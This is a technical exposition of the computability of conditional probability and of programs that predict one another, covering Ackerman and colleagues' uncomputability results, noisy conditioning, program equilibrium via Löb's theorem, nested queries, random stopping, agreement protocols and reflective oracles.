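Andrei Kolmogorov's 1933 definition conditions on a measured quantity X instead of a single event. The conditional probability of an event R given X is a function f of the measured value. For every set S of values, the integral of f over S, weighted by the distribution of X, must equal the probability that R holds and X lies in S. If a value x has probability 0, changing f(x) doesn't affect these integrals, so the definition alone doesn't determine f(x). But if f can be chosen to be continuous at x, and X has a positive probability of falling in each interval around x, every such choice gives the same f(x).

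Sometimes no version of the conditional expectation is continuous. In an example from Ackerman and colleagues, a program flips a coin. On heads, it draws X from a list of all the rationals between 0 and 1, each with positive probability. On tails, it draws X uniformly between 0 and 1. Given X, the probability of heads is 1 if X is rational and 0 if it is irrational, except on a set of values with probability 0. A program that reads X digit by digit cannot compute this probability, because any finite string of digits fits both rational and irrational numbers. But if it reports 1 when X is extremely close to one of the first k rationals on the list, and 0 otherwise, its average error shrinks to 0 at a known rate as k grows.

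A conditional expectation can be uncomputable even where continuity determines its value. *Conditional probabilities and van Lambalgen theorem revisited* (2016) contains a simple example, a version of which uses the number h. A program draws X uniformly between 0 and 1 and counts the number n of zeros at the start of X's binary expansion. It runs the first n ordinary programs for n steps each and adds up the weights 2⁻ⁱ of those that have halted to get aₙ. It then draws Y uniformly between aₙ and 1. As X approaches 0, aₙ approaches h, so given X = 0, Y is uniform between h and 1. The conditional expectation of Y is then (1 + h)/2, so a program that computed it could be used to compute h.

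### Why no general method exists

The last example fails at only one value of X, which has probability 0. Ackerman and colleagues proved two broader results, one about programs that must handle every joint distribution and one about a single joint distribution.

A general program fails because conditioning is discontinuous. For any joint distribution of X and Y and any value x with probability 0, we can multiply all the probabilities by 1 − ε and put the remaining ε on outcomes where X = x, with Y distributed however we like. This changes no probability by more than ε, but the conditional distribution of Y given X = x becomes the one we chose. A program can read only a finite part of the description of a joint distribution before it prints anything, and that part never rules out such a change.

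Suppose a program A reads programs that describe joint distributions and outputs statements about the conditional distribution at x, such as "Y is below 1/2 with probability more than 0.3". Suppose also that A never outputs a false statement. Ackerman and colleagues use the recursion theorem to show that every computable joint distribution then has a description for which A outputs nothing informative.

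To build the description, we write a program D that has access to its own source code and runs A on it. Until A outputs a claim, D keeps printing better approximations to the original distribution. If A ever outputs a claim, D switches to a nearby distribution that fits everything printed so far but makes the claim false. A would then have output a false claim about D, which we assumed it never does. So A outputs nothing, D never switches, and D describes the original distribution.

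This argument still allows a separate program for each joint distribution. The central construction of Ackerman and colleagues rules that out by encoding the halting times of all programs in one computable pair, N and X. N is the index of an ordinary program, starting from 0, and equals n with probability (4/5) × 5⁻ⁿ. X is a number between 0 and 1, generated one binary digit at a time. To produce digit k, the construction runs program N for k steps. If the program halts at exactly step k, the digit is 0 with probability 2/3. Otherwise it is a fair coin flip. Each digit takes finitely many steps, so the joint distribution is computable.

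If program n never halts, X is uniform given N = n, and its density p(x | n) is 1. If program n halts at step k, the density is 4/3 where digit k of x is 0 and 2/3 where it is 1. By Bayes' rule,

P(N = 0 | X = x) = p(x | 0) / (p(x | 0) + p(x | 1)/5 + p(x | 2)/25 + …).

Let T be three times the denominator. Then T = t₀ + t₁/5 + t₂/25 + …, where each tₙ is 2, 3 or 4, and tₙ is 3 exactly when program n never halts. A program that computed the conditional probability at x = 1/3, for example, could also compute T, because p(1/3 | 0) is a fixed fraction that we can build into the program. T lies between 2.5 and 3 if t₀ is 2, between 3.5 and 4 if t₀ is 3, and between 4.5 and 5 if t₀ is 4, so an approximation to within 0.2 is enough to determine t₀. Subtracting t₀ from T and multiplying by 5 gives t₁ + t₂/5 + …, from which the program can find t₁ in the same way, and so on. The program could then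 decide for every n whether program n halts, which is impossible.

Ackerman and colleagues prove the stronger result that no program computes these conditional probabilities on any set of values that contains X with probability above 5/6. They also prove that no program can make the average error as small as requested, although one could in the example with the rationals.

Making the densities smooth does not make the conditional expectation computable. The densities above jump between 2/3 and 4/3, but Ackerman and colleagues also build a version with infinitely differentiable densities. It leaves each density unchanged on at least three quarters of the interval, which is enough to recover the halting problem. Smooth densities can still have arbitrarily fine ripples. If program n halts at step k, its density repeats a pattern of width 2⁻ᵏ. No program can bound k in advance, so a density that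 looks flat at one resolution may have ripples at a finer one.

The conditional probabilities in the central construction are still limit-computable when x is computable and its binary expansion doesn't end. A can run every program for t steps, treat those that haven't halted as if they never will, and let t grow. The later paper *On computability and disintegration* (Ackerman, Freer and Roy, 2015) proves that, for joint distributions with a unique continuous conditional distribution, conditioning is in general exactly as hard as finding the limit of a sequence that converges at an unknown rate.

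### Discrete values, known densities and noise

Ackerman and colleagues identify several common situations in which a program can condition on a measurement. In the simplest, X is discrete, so each of its possible values has positive probability, and a program can tell those values apart. A finds an interval around the observed value that contains no other possible value, and conditions on X lying in that interval, which A can check.

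Bayes' rule covers many continuous measurements. Suppose X has a density p(x | y) for each possible value y of another quantity Y, and one program computes this density for all x and y. If the density is also positive and bounded, then

E[V | X = x] = E[V · p(x | Y)] / E[p(x | Y)]

for any bounded computable V that depends on Y. Both averages on the right are averages of bounded quantities, so A can compute them and divide. In the central construction the densities exist and never exceed 4/3, but no single program computes p(x | n) for every n, since it would have to find out whether program n halts.

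Measurement noise supplies a suitable density. Suppose A wants to condition on U but sees only X = U + E, where the noise E is independent of U and V and has a bounded computable density g. The density of X given U = u is then g(x − u), so

E[V | X = x] = E[V · g(x − U)] / E[g(x − U)].

If the noise is Gaussian, the denominator is always positive. A can compute this conditional expectation even if it can't compute the one given U itself. A can also sample by drawing worlds and keeping each with probability proportional to g(x − U). In the central construction, the noise blurs ripples much finer than its width, so A can treat programs that run for a long time almost as if they never halted.

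As the noise shrinks to 0, the answers converge to the conditional expectation given the exact value of U, if that expectation is continuous. But Ackerman and colleagues show that no program can always calculate how little noise is enough for a requested accuracy. The pair X and Y built from h shows why. If A reads X with a little Gaussian noise and the reading is 0, A's expected value for Y is an average of the numbers (1 + aₙ)/2, weighted mostly toward large n. This average is slightly below (1 + h)/2, and the gap depends on how fast aₙ approaches h, which no program can bound.

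If A has seen n coin flips of a longer sequence, it is conditioning on an event of probability 2⁻ⁿ that it can check. By a theorem of Paul Lévy, the conditional expectation of V converges to V's actual value with probability 1 as n grows. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2024), in *Algorithmic Randomness, Effective Disintegrations, and Rates of Convergence to the Truth*, studied how fast this happens. If V is non-negative and lower semicomputable, and its mean is computable, then for almost every sequence, a program that can read the whole sequence can compute how many flips are enough for a given error. This can fail if the mean is finite but may be uncomputable. They construct a setting in which almost every sequence has some such V whose conditional expectations converge at no computable rate.

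### Conditioning on another agent's credence

Ackerman and colleagues' theorems apply to the condition "B's credence equals q" because B's credence is a random variable for A, though they do not discuss agents that reason about one another. What A can compute depends on which values the credence can take.

In the card game, Ann's credence that Bob has exactly one ace has only five possible values. It is 19.4% if and only if she holds two aces. Someone who learns that her credence is 19.4% before seeing any cards can therefore condition on her holding two aces, and the expected number of aces in Bob's hand is 2 × 5/47, or about 0.21. Knowing her credence to within three percentage points would also be enough, because the nearest other possible values are 10.6% and 26.5%.

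If other possible credences lie arbitrarily close to q, approximations are no longer enough, because no approximation can show that the credence is exactly q. For example, suppose B draws ordinary program n with probability 2⁻ⁿ. B's credence in rain is 1/2 + 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ if that program halts after exactly k steps, and 1/2 if it never halts. B can compute this credence to any accuracy by running the program for long enough. But the credence equals 1/2 exactly when the program never halts. This condition has probability 1 − h, and given the condition, each program n that never halts has probability at least 2⁻ⁿ. By the same argument as for halting programs, A can't compute these conditional probabilities.

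A credence can also be continuous. Suppose B has measured the bias of a coin exactly, so B's credence in heads equals the bias. If the bias is X from the central construction, no program can compute the probability that N = 0 given that B's credence is 1/3.

In both examples, noise makes the calculation possible. Suppose A reads B's credence with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ = 0.01. If the reading is r, A weights each world by exp(−(r − p)²/(2σ²)), where p is B's credence in that world, and takes the weighted average. Approximations of p are enough, because a small error in p changes the weight only slightly.

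Suppose the reading in the example with the ordinary programs is exactly 0.5. Worlds in which the program never halts keep their full weight. A program that halts after 5 steps keeps about 30% of its weight, and one that halts after 10 steps keeps 99.9%. A can compute the result, but the reading hardly distinguishes programs that never halt from those that halt after 10 steps or more. Making the noise ten times smaller only lets A distinguish programs that run about three steps longer.

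An expectation conditioned on a noisy reading of B's credence is a different quantity from one conditioned on the exact credence. If B reports its credence exactly, A can add noise to the report and condition on the result, which is computable but discards information. The noise must be independent of whatever A is predicting, and A must be able to compute the noise's density.

### Allowing only observable conditions

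Instead of adding noise, Di Gianantonio and Edalat (2025), in *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Conditional Probability and Bayesian Updating in Programming*, restrict which conditions a program may use. They represent a condition by a pair of events, O₁ and O₂, that cannot both happen. O₁ contains the worlds in which a program can confirm that the condition holds, and O₂ those in which it can confirm that the condition fails. Some worlds may belong to neither. They define the probability of R given the pair as

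P(R ∩ O₁) / (1 − P(O₂)),

where R is also an event that a program can confirm.

The usual quotient P(R ∩ O₁)/P(O₁) can rise or fall as a program confirms more worlds in O₁. The new formula avoids this by using the second event, O₂. Confirming more worlds in O₁ can only raise the numerator, and confirming more in O₂ can only lower the denominator, so the value never falls and every partial calculation gives a lower bound.

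The formula also describes a form of rejection sampling. The sampler accepts a world once it confirms that the world is in O₁, draws a new world once it confirms that the world is in O₂, and runs forever if the world is in neither. The probability that it rejects j worlds and then accepts one in which R holds is P(O₂)ʲ × P(R ∩ O₁). Adding these probabilities over j = 0, 1, 2, … gives the formula.

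Di Gianantonio and Edalat prove that this conditional probability is computable in the sense of domain theory, where programs approximate objects by adding information step by step. For probabilities, this means that a program can produce rising lower bounds. If P(O₁) + P(O₂) = 1, the result equals the ordinary conditional probability. Its total is then 1, so upper bounds can be computed from the lower bounds. If some probability belongs to neither event, the result can be too low. In the example with halting programs, O₁ is the event that the program halts. If O₂ is empty, each halting program gets probability 2⁻ⁿ instead of 2⁻ⁿ/h, and the total is h instead of 1.

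For a continuous credence, A can't use "B's credence equals q" as a condition in this framework, because no finite calculation can confirm it. O₁ is then empty and the formula gives 0. A can use an interval instead, with O₁ for credences strictly inside it and O₂ for credences strictly outside. The endpoints belong to neither. Suppose B's credence is 0.6 or 0.7 with equal probability and the interval runs from 0.5 to 0.7. The formula gives "B's credence is 0.6" a probability of 1/2, but the ordinary conditional probability, given a credence strictly inside the interval, is 1. A can avoid this discrepancy by moving the endpoints slightly, because for every computable distribution a program can find endpoints with probability 0 arbitrarily close to the original ones.

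The framework thus avoids the uncomputable cases of Ackerman and colleagues by excluding the conditions that produce them. For exact measurements of continuous quantities, a program in Di Gianantonio and Edalat's language can weight each sampled world by a conditional density, as in Bayes' rule. The programmer has to supply that density.

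## Two programs that predict each other

In the examples so far, A could finish calculating B's probabilities without waiting for B to finish a calculation about A. Suppose instead that each program contains the other's source code, as the recursion theorem allows. A runs B and prints whatever B prints. B runs A and prints the opposite. Running A starts a copy of B, which starts a copy of A, and so on, so no copy ever prints anything.

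LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues describe this regress in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Two programs that try to cooperate safely by simulating each other and copying the other's choice never reach a decision.

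The regress can occur even when consistent probabilities exist. Let a and b be the probabilities that A and B print 1. If A copies B and B reverses A, then a = b and b = 1 − a, so a = b = 1/2. If both programs copy, the only requirement is a = b, so they can share any value from 0 to 1. Running the programs doesn't produce any of these solutions, because no run ever halts. The brute-force method from the first section fails for the same reason. It counts simulated runs that have halted, so its bounds on a and b stay at 0 and 1.

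### Why no predictor works for every program

A might try to avoid the regress by analysing B's code instead of running it. A short argument shows that no general method can succeed. Suppose a program P reads the source code of any probabilistic program and estimates the probability that it prints 1. We make three assumptions about P, which we can call halting, accuracy and access:

- P returns an estimate for every program (halting).
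- If a program halts almost surely, P's estimate is within 1/8 of the true probability (accuracy).
- The programs that P has to predict may themselves run P (access).

By the recursion theorem, we can write a program D that obtains its own source code and runs P on it to estimate the probability that D prints 1. D prints 0 if the estimate is at least 1/2, and prints 1 otherwise. Writing D requires the access assumption. Running P is the only step that could take forever, so the halting assumption ensures that D always finishes and that the accuracy assumption applies to it. If the estimate is at least 1/2, D never prints 1, and the estimate is wrong by at least 1/2. If the estimate is below 1/2, D always prints 1, and the estimate is wrong by more than 1/2. Therefore, no program P can satisfy all three assumptions.

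By the same argument, if a predictor always halts and other programs can run it, it cannot guarantee an error below 1/2. A program that always returns 1/2 is never wrong by more than 1/2, so no such predictor does better in the worst case.

Letting P flip coins does not help. Suppose P halts almost surely and its estimate is within 1/8 of the true probability at least two thirds of the time. A new version of D computes by brute force the chance that P's estimate of the probability that D prints 1 is at least 1/2, with an error of at most 0.1. D then prints 0 if the result is at least 1/2, and 1 otherwise. In both cases, P's estimate is wrong by at least 1/2 on at least 40% of its runs, which contradicts the assumption.

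### What it costs to drop an assumption

If P is not required to halt, it can be the brute-force method, which is accurate for every program that halts almost surely. The program D built from this P never halts, because D waits for a simulation of D to finish, so P does not have to be accurate about D. However, P may never return an answer about programs that depend on P's answer, and an agent that interacts with such programs needs those answers. A time limit would make P halt, but the proof would then apply again, and P would be wrong about some program that halts.

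It is hard to deny other programs access to P if P is an ordinary program, because anyone can copy its text into another program. We can instead limit which programs P has to predict. For example, P can find the exact output probabilities of all programs that stop within a million steps by simulating them on every string of a million coin flips. P takes much longer than a million steps, so none of those programs has time to run P on its own code. But two agents cannot predict each other this way, since each would have to run for longer than the other. A halting oracle has a similar limitation. It lets A compute the output probabilities of all ordinary programs that halt almost surely, but not those of programs that use the same oracle. Reflective oracles, which the next section describes, remove this limitation by allowing some answers to be random.

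Accuracy can fail in several ways; for example, logical inductors become accurate only in the long run. A program can instead search for proofs, though it will sometimes find none. LaVictoire and colleagues' FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. Limiting the length of proofs ensures that FairBot always halts.

Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other if both search far enough for a proof. This follows from Löb's theorem. If a standard formal system for arithmetic proves "if S has a proof, then S is true" for some statement S, then it also proves S. Let S be the statement that FairBot cooperates with its copy. FairBot's code makes it easy to prove that if S has a proof, then S is true, so by the theorem S has a proof. The proof search leads to cooperation even though mutual defection would also have been consistent.

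Proof search can also lead to mutual defection. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, discuss a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. The same argument, with "defects" in place of "cooperates", implies that two copies of this program defect against each other if they search far enough, even though the program sounds more trusting than FairBot.

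A proof search cannot predict a program like D either. Suppose a program searches for a proof of at most k characters that it will print 1, then prints 0 if it finds one and 1 otherwise. If the formal system proves only true statements, the search finds no proof, so it makes no false prediction and the program prints 1. We can prove that the program prints 1 by writing out the whole search, but that proof is longer than k characters, so the search misses this true prediction.

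### A model that contains itself

Wentworth's *A Self-Embedded Probabilistic Model*, a reply to *Embedded Agency*, argues that it is easy to write down a model of a world that includes both the agent and the model itself. The paper describes a Turing machine that receives input and random bits at every step. A finite set of rules gives the tape, the head and the output at each step in terms of earlier steps. These rules define a probability distribution over infinitely many variables, but a program only has to calculate the variables needed to answer a given question. The machine can store the rules on its own starting tape, using the same quotation trick as the recursion theorem.

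Wentworth says the difficulty is that some questions about the model have no answer. The machine's output at step 1,000 always has a definite probability distribution. If the machine requests that distribution, a correct calculation may finish only after step 1,000, too late for the machine to change that output.

Wentworth's problematic question is about the machine's first non-blank output, not its output at a particular step. The machine prints blanks while it calculates whether 0 or 1 is less likely to be that output, and then prints the less likely value. The calculation may never finish, in which case there is no such output and even an observer with unlimited computing power could not say what its value is. Wentworth points out that printing 0 and 1 with probability 1/2 each would be consistent, but that this would require a different method of probabilistic reasoning.

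Wentworth concludes that the task is to enlarge the set of questions that have answers, and that an agent may not need all of them. An agent does need to update on evidence and compare actions. In a game, comparing actions often requires knowing what the other program will do, and that question can lack an answer. The question of what the other program will have printed by step 1,000 always has an answer, but it may be "nothing yet".

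### Fixed depth

One way to stop the regress is to give each run a level. A program at level n runs the other at level n − 1, and at level 0 it follows a rule that ignores the other, so every run halts. Stuhlmüller and Goodman's programs do this with nested queries. A query runs a random program and returns the distribution of its results, given that a condition holds. That program can itself make queries about other agents.

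*Reasoning about "Reasoning about Reasoning"* (Zhang and Amin, 2022) gives a version of Stuhlmüller and Goodman's game in which Alice and Bob want to meet at one of two cafés. Going by taste alone, Alice would choose café A with probability 0.8 and Bob with probability 0.45. Alice's query draws a café according to her taste, draws Bob's café from a query about Bob one level down, and keeps only the cases in which the two cafés match. Bob's query does the same with Alice's choice, except at level 0, where he follows his taste.

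Keeping only the matches multiplies the two agents' odds. Alice's taste gives odds of 4 to 1 for café A, and Bob's gives 9 to 11. At depth 1, Alice's odds are 4 × 9/11 = 36/11, a probability of 76.6%. Each further level multiplies her odds by 36/11, so her probability rises to 91.5% at depth 2 and 97.2% at depth 3. At depth 8, the odds are about 13,000 to 1.

The result can depend on the rule at level 0, though in this example the dependence is weak at depth 8. If Bob chose café A with probability 1% at level 0, Alice would still choose it with probability 99.4%. But if Alice's taste gave café A a probability of 55%, her odds of 11 to 9 would cancel Bob's, and the dependence would not weaken with depth. At every depth, she would choose café A with probability 50% if Bob's probability at level 0 was 45%, and 1.2% if it was 1%.

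Sometimes the answer never settles as the depth increases. If A copies B, B reverses A, and both print 1 at level 0, then A prints 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 and so on at successive depths from 0. Adding two levels always changes the answer, and no depth gives the consistent probability of 1/2.

Zhang and Amin also define what nested queries mean without a depth limit. The definition could easily become circular, because the weight of a run that makes a query depends on the probability that the query's condition holds, and that probability is itself an average over runs. They avoid this by giving each run a budget of n steps and letting its queries use only the steps that remain. As n grows, the total weight of the runs that have returned a value never falls, and the total weight including unfinished runs never rises, so both converge.

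If all randomness comes from coin flips and all weights are fractions, a program can calculate both totals exactly for each n. It can then divide the weight of the runs that have returned a particular value by the total weight to get rising lower bounds on that value's probability. If the two totals converge to the same positive number, the program can also find upper bounds. But a definition that covers every program also covers those that never return anything, such as Alice and Bob's program without a depth limit.

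Zhang and Amin prove that the agents in the café game can call each other directly, without inner queries. An inner query divides all weights by a number that does not depend on the outer agent's choice, so the outer query's own division cancels it. *Compositional Inference for Bayesian Networks and Causality* (2025) uses algebraic rules to remove inner queries from a similar program.

### Random stopping

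Caspar Oesterheld proposed in 2019 that programs stop the regress at random. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes the simplest version. The program cooperates immediately with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the simulated action. When two such programs play each other, each simulation may start another, but each has probability ε of ending the chain, so the chain ends with probability 1.

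The same change makes the copying and reversing programs halt almost surely. With probability 0.1, each program prints 1 immediately. Otherwise, A copies a run of B, and B prints the opposite of a run of A. Their output probabilities satisfy

a = 0.1 + 0.9b,

b = 0.1 + 0.9(1 − a).

Substituting the second equation into the first gives a = 1 − 0.81a. Therefore a = 1/1.81, or about 0.552, and b = 0.91/1.81, or about 0.503.

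We can also find a by following the chain of calls. If the chain ends after 0, 1, 2, 3, … nested calls, A prints 1, 1, 0, 0, …, the same pattern as with fixed depth. The chain ends after exactly k nested calls with probability 0.1 × 0.9ᵏ, so a is the average of these outputs weighted by those probabilities. A third program can approximate a by simulating the chain up to some depth. The chain makes nine nested calls on average, and the probability that it is still unfinished after 44 is 0.9⁴⁴, or about 0.97%, so stopping the simulation there leaves an error below 1%.

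As the stopping probability approaches 0, both a and b approach 1/2, the only consistent solution without stopping. But if both programs instead copy each other, they print 1 with probability 1 for every positive stopping probability, because the chain always ends with a 1. If they printed 0 when they stopped, they would always print 0. When several solutions are consistent, what the programs print when they stop can determine which solution they reach, even if they rarely stop.

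Random stopping gives A a sample of B's output, but A may need B's probability, b. Suppose that whenever A does not stop immediately, it tries to compute b to within 1/8 by brute force. B stops immediately with probability 0.1, and with probability 0.09 it runs A and A stops immediately. In the other 81% of cases, B waits for A to finish the same calculation. The undecided probability therefore never falls below 81%, and A's calculation never finishes.

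A could instead estimate b by running B many times, but if B does the same with A, the simulations may never end. Cooper and colleagues point out that a program that stops immediately with probability ε and otherwise simulates two others starts 2 − 2ε new simulations on average. If every program does this and ε is 0.1, each starts 1.8 on average, and the process halts with probability 1/9. With k simulations per program instead of two, ε must be at least 1 − 1/k for the process to halt almost surely. By Hoeffding's inequality, 119 runs are enough to estimate b to within 1/8 with 95% confidence. For two programs that both ran this many simulations to halt almost surely, they would have to stop immediately more than 99% of the time, which leaves almost nothing to predict.

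Cooper and colleagues ensure that programs running multiple simulations halt by giving all programs the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If this count, T, is 0, the program acts immediately. Otherwise it simulates every program, including itself, on shortened versions of the sequence with between 1 and T numbers removed from the start. Each simulated program therefore has a smaller count than the program simulating it, so the simulations nest at most T levels deep, however many programs each level simulates.

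The simulations work like earlier rounds of a repeated game. Each program simulates what the others would have done with smaller counts and responds to that history, but it does not simulate what they do with the current count. The programs therefore halt without predicting one another's current actions, so they do not contradict the impossibility proof.

This is enough to support cooperation. The programs can sustain any expected payoffs that the players can jointly achieve and that give each player more than the others could limit them to. No player can gain by submitting a different program. Cooper and colleagues prove that without a shared random sequence, programs that rely on simulation can't always match the outcomes that programs can sustain by comparing source code.

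Researchers disagree about whether simulation is better than proof search. Cooper and colleagues note that proving what a large neural network will output can be difficult or impossible, whereas simulation only requires running the network. In response to the claim that simulation is more efficient, Critch and colleagues argue that a well-designed proof search can resolve some loops without going through them.

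Even threshold questions are decidable for some programs with random stopping. *Model Checking Probabilistic Operator Precedence Automata* (Pontiggia, Bartocci and Chiari, 2024) studies a café game in which Bob thinks about Alice with probability p and otherwise follows his own taste. Its programs have finitely many states, apart from the list of unfinished calls. The probabilities that calls finish therefore satisfy finitely many polynomial equations, and known algorithms can decide whether a solution lies above or below a given fraction.

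Their programs implement conditions by rejection, so a query starts again whenever the two cafés differ, and these restarts can prevent it from halting. Suppose neither agent prefers either café. Each comparison then succeeds half the time, so on average a query about Alice makes two queries about Bob, and a query about Bob makes p/(1 − p/2) queries about Alice. A query halts with probability 1 only if the product of these averages is at most 1, which requires p ≤ 2/5. If p is 1/2, a query about Alice runs forever with probability 1/3, even though by symmetry the agents should choose each café with probability 1/2.

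### Exchanging estimates

Agents can also avoid the regress by exchanging messages. In Aaronson's protocol, Alice and Bob take turns announcing their expectations of a quantity between 0 and 1. Alice's first message depends only on her own information. To interpret it, Bob has to work out what she would have said in each world, but he doesn't have to predict any later message. The depth of the reasoning is therefore at most the number of messages so far.

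The bound of 1/(δε²) messages follows from an argument about averages. Let x be the expectation that Alice has announced, and y Bob's expectation after hearing it. Over all the worlds in which Alice would announce x, the average of y is also x. The mean of y² therefore exceeds the mean of x² by the mean of (y − x)². If x and y differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, the increase is more than δε². Each further message raises the mean square by more than δε² again, until the agents agree to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Since the mean square cannot exceed 1, they reach this agreement after at most 1/(δε²) messages. For ε = δ = 0.1, the bound is 1,000 messages, regardless of the number of worlds.

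In Aaronson's example, Bob says there is a 5% chance that useful quantum computers will exist by 2050, and Alice replies that she thinks the chance is 90%. If both are ideal reasoners with a common prior, the same averaging implies that Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average.

When agents with limited computing power imitate this conversation, Alice first draws K worlds that she considers possible. For each one, she draws K worlds that Bob would consider possible there, then K that she would consider possible in each of those, and so on. With one level for each of R messages, this takes about Kᴿ samples. Aaronson's bound on the amount of computation is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), but does not grow with the number of facts that describe a world. The agents must be able to sample from each other's information cells as well as their own.

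The result relies on the common prior. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) extends it to N agents that must first construct a common prior. For a single question with D possible states, they need at most on the order of N²D + N⁷/(δε)² messages. This bound now depends on the number of states, which can be exponential in the number of facts. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) instead gives protocols that run in polynomial time and need no assumptions about the underlying distribution.

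Two programs can agree on an inaccurate estimate. Suppose Alice and Bob each see one fair coin flip and estimate the probability that the flips match. Both say 1/2, so they agree immediately and learn nothing from each other's announcements, even though their two observations together determine the answer. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists as an open question the conditions under which the agreed estimate is approximately correct.

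The protocol also requires that the conversation not change the quantity being estimated. Suppose the agents are estimating the probability that Bob will print 1, and Bob prints 1 exactly when Alice's last estimate is below 1/2. Alice knows her own estimate, so she knows what Bob will print, and her estimate must be 0 or 1. If it is 0, Bob prints 1, and if it is 1, he prints 0. No estimate is consistent with what Bob does, so the agents have no fixed quantity to agree about.

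## Reflective oracles: answers that may be random at the threshold

In that last example, no estimate is right because Alice's estimate determines what Bob prints in the same way on every run. The contradiction disappears if the prediction Bob reacts to can be above 1/2 on some runs and below 1/2 on others. Bob then prints 1 on only some runs, so a probability of 1/2 can be correct. Reflective oracles apply this idea to all programs at once.

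An oracle is a device that a program can query for answers it might be unable to compute. The halting oracle of the previous section gives fixed answers and cannot predict the programs that use it. Kusum notes that a program with a stronger oracle of the same kind can compute the best predictions about programs that use the weaker oracle, but not about programs that use the stronger one. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that use the same oracle.

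### The definition

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, define the oracle for programs that halt almost surely and print 0 or 1. A query names a program and a fraction p, and asks whether the program's probability of printing 1 is above p. The program may itself query the oracle. The answers must follow three rules:

- If the probability is above p, the answer is 1.
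- If the probability is below p, the answer is 0.
- If the probability equals p, the answer may be 0, 1 or random, with any chance of each.

Answers to separate calls are independent, even when the calls repeat the same query. A list that gives the probability of the answer 1 for every query therefore describes an oracle completely, and every list that satisfies the rules describes a reflective oracle.

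*Topological truth predicates* (Fallenstein 2014) gave an earlier version of this idea for sentences of set theory. Christiano replied in a comment that a version for programs would be easier to follow, and proposed an early form of the oracle that returns a number within 1/n of the probability.

The first section showed that no program can settle every threshold question, even about computable probabilities. A reflective oracle always answers, but an answer of 1 establishes only that the probability is at least p, and an answer of 0 only that it is at most p. If the same query returns both answers, the probability is exactly p. Getting the same answer every time doesn't rule out that the probability is exactly p, because the oracle may give a fixed answer at the threshold too.

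Wyeth and colleagues use a form of the definition that also covers programs that may fail to halt. For every program T and input x there must be a number q such that

P(T prints 1 on x) ≤ q ≤ 1 − P(T prints 0 on x).

The oracle answers 1 if p is below q and 0 if p is above q. The answer may be random only when p equals q. If T halts almost surely and prints 0 or 1, the two bounds are equal and q is the probability that T prints 1.

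### Completion

If T has a positive chance of never halting, the bounds differ, and q can lie anywhere between them. For example, if a program flips a coin, prints 1 on heads and loops forever on tails, its q can be any number from 1/2 to 1. If q is 0.8, the oracle treats the program as if it printed 1 on 60% of the runs that never end and 0 on the other 40%. Wyeth and colleagues call this completion, because it turns a semimeasure into a probability measure.

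An agent cannot tell from the answers alone whether any probability was missing. A program that prints 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2 can have the same q. An agent that wants to use q as an output probability must therefore know from another source that the program halts almost surely. Two programs with identical output probabilities can also have different values of q if both sometimes fail to halt.

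For programs with more than two possible outputs, the oracle has a separate q for each output. Each q must be at least the probability of its output, and the q's must add up to 1. If a program prints "a" half the time, prints "b" a quarter of the time and otherwise loops, the oracle can divide the missing quarter among all the program's allowed outputs. *Multibit reflective oracles* extends completion to programs that print an endless stream of bits. If such a program stops printing, the oracle assigns probabilities to the bits that never arrive.

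*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* uses a looser definition that lets the oracle answer at random throughout the gap. The answers then may not switch from 1 to 0 at a single number. A search for the switch can end at different numbers on different runs, and the completed probability is the average of those numbers. The two definitions agree for programs that halt almost surely.

### Two programs that ask about themselves

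By the recursion theorem, a program can query the oracle about itself. Two programs, Reverser and Follower, each query the oracle about whether their own probability of printing 1 is above 1/2. Reverser prints the opposite of the answer, and Follower prints the answer. Both halt after one query, so q is the true probability of printing 1. Let r be the probability that the oracle answers 1.

| Supposed value of q | Oracle's answer | Reverser's probability of printing 1 | Follower's probability of printing 1 |
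|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | Always 0 | 1, a contradiction | 0, consistent with q = 0 |
| Exactly 1/2 | 1 with probability r | 1 − r, consistent if r = 1/2 | r, consistent if r = 1/2 |
| Above 1/2 | Always 1 | 0, a contradiction | 1, consistent with q = 1 |

For Reverser, every reflective oracle must have q = 1/2 and answer the query with a fair coin flip. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) calls such a program a "liar" machine, after the liar paradox.

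Follower's q can only be 0, 1/2 or 1. If q were 0.7, for example, the oracle would always answer 1, so Follower would always print 1 and q would be 1.

Wyeth and colleagues show that if the programs in a set query the oracle only about programs in that set, any answers that satisfy the rules for the set can be extended to a complete reflective oracle. Follower asks only about itself, so for each of its three values there is a reflective oracle that assigns it. Neither Follower's code nor the definition of a reflective oracle determines which value that is, so no analysis of the code could predict what Follower prints. The oracle fixes one consistent answer, and other programs can find out which by querying it. A reader asked Fallenstein what happens in games with several equilibria, and the reply was that the choice "gets outsourced to the oracle".

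### Finding a probability without running the program

A can find B's value of q by binary search. A first queries p = 1/2. If the answer is 1, q lies between 1/2 and 1, and if it is 0, q lies between 0 and 1/2. A then repeats this with the midpoint of the remaining interval. If q is 1/3, the first five queries are 1/2, 1/4, 3/8, 5/16 and 11/32. The answers are 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, which leaves the interval from 5/16 to 11/32. Each query halves the interval, so ten queries reduce the error to less than 0.001.

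One of the queries may equal q and get a random answer. This does no harm, because q is then an endpoint of the remaining interval whichever answer comes back. For example, when A searches for Reverser's q, which is 1/2, the first query is p = 1/2. If the answer is 1, the next queries are 3/4, 5/8 and 9/16, which all get the answer 0, and the interval shrinks towards 1/2 from above. If the first answer is 0, the interval shrinks towards 1/2 from below.

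A never runs B, and the search uses only B's source code, so it doesn't matter how long B takes or whether B queries the oracle about A. For the program in the first section that flips a coin until heads outnumber tails, seven queries reduce the error to 0.01, while brute force takes about 6,400 flips.

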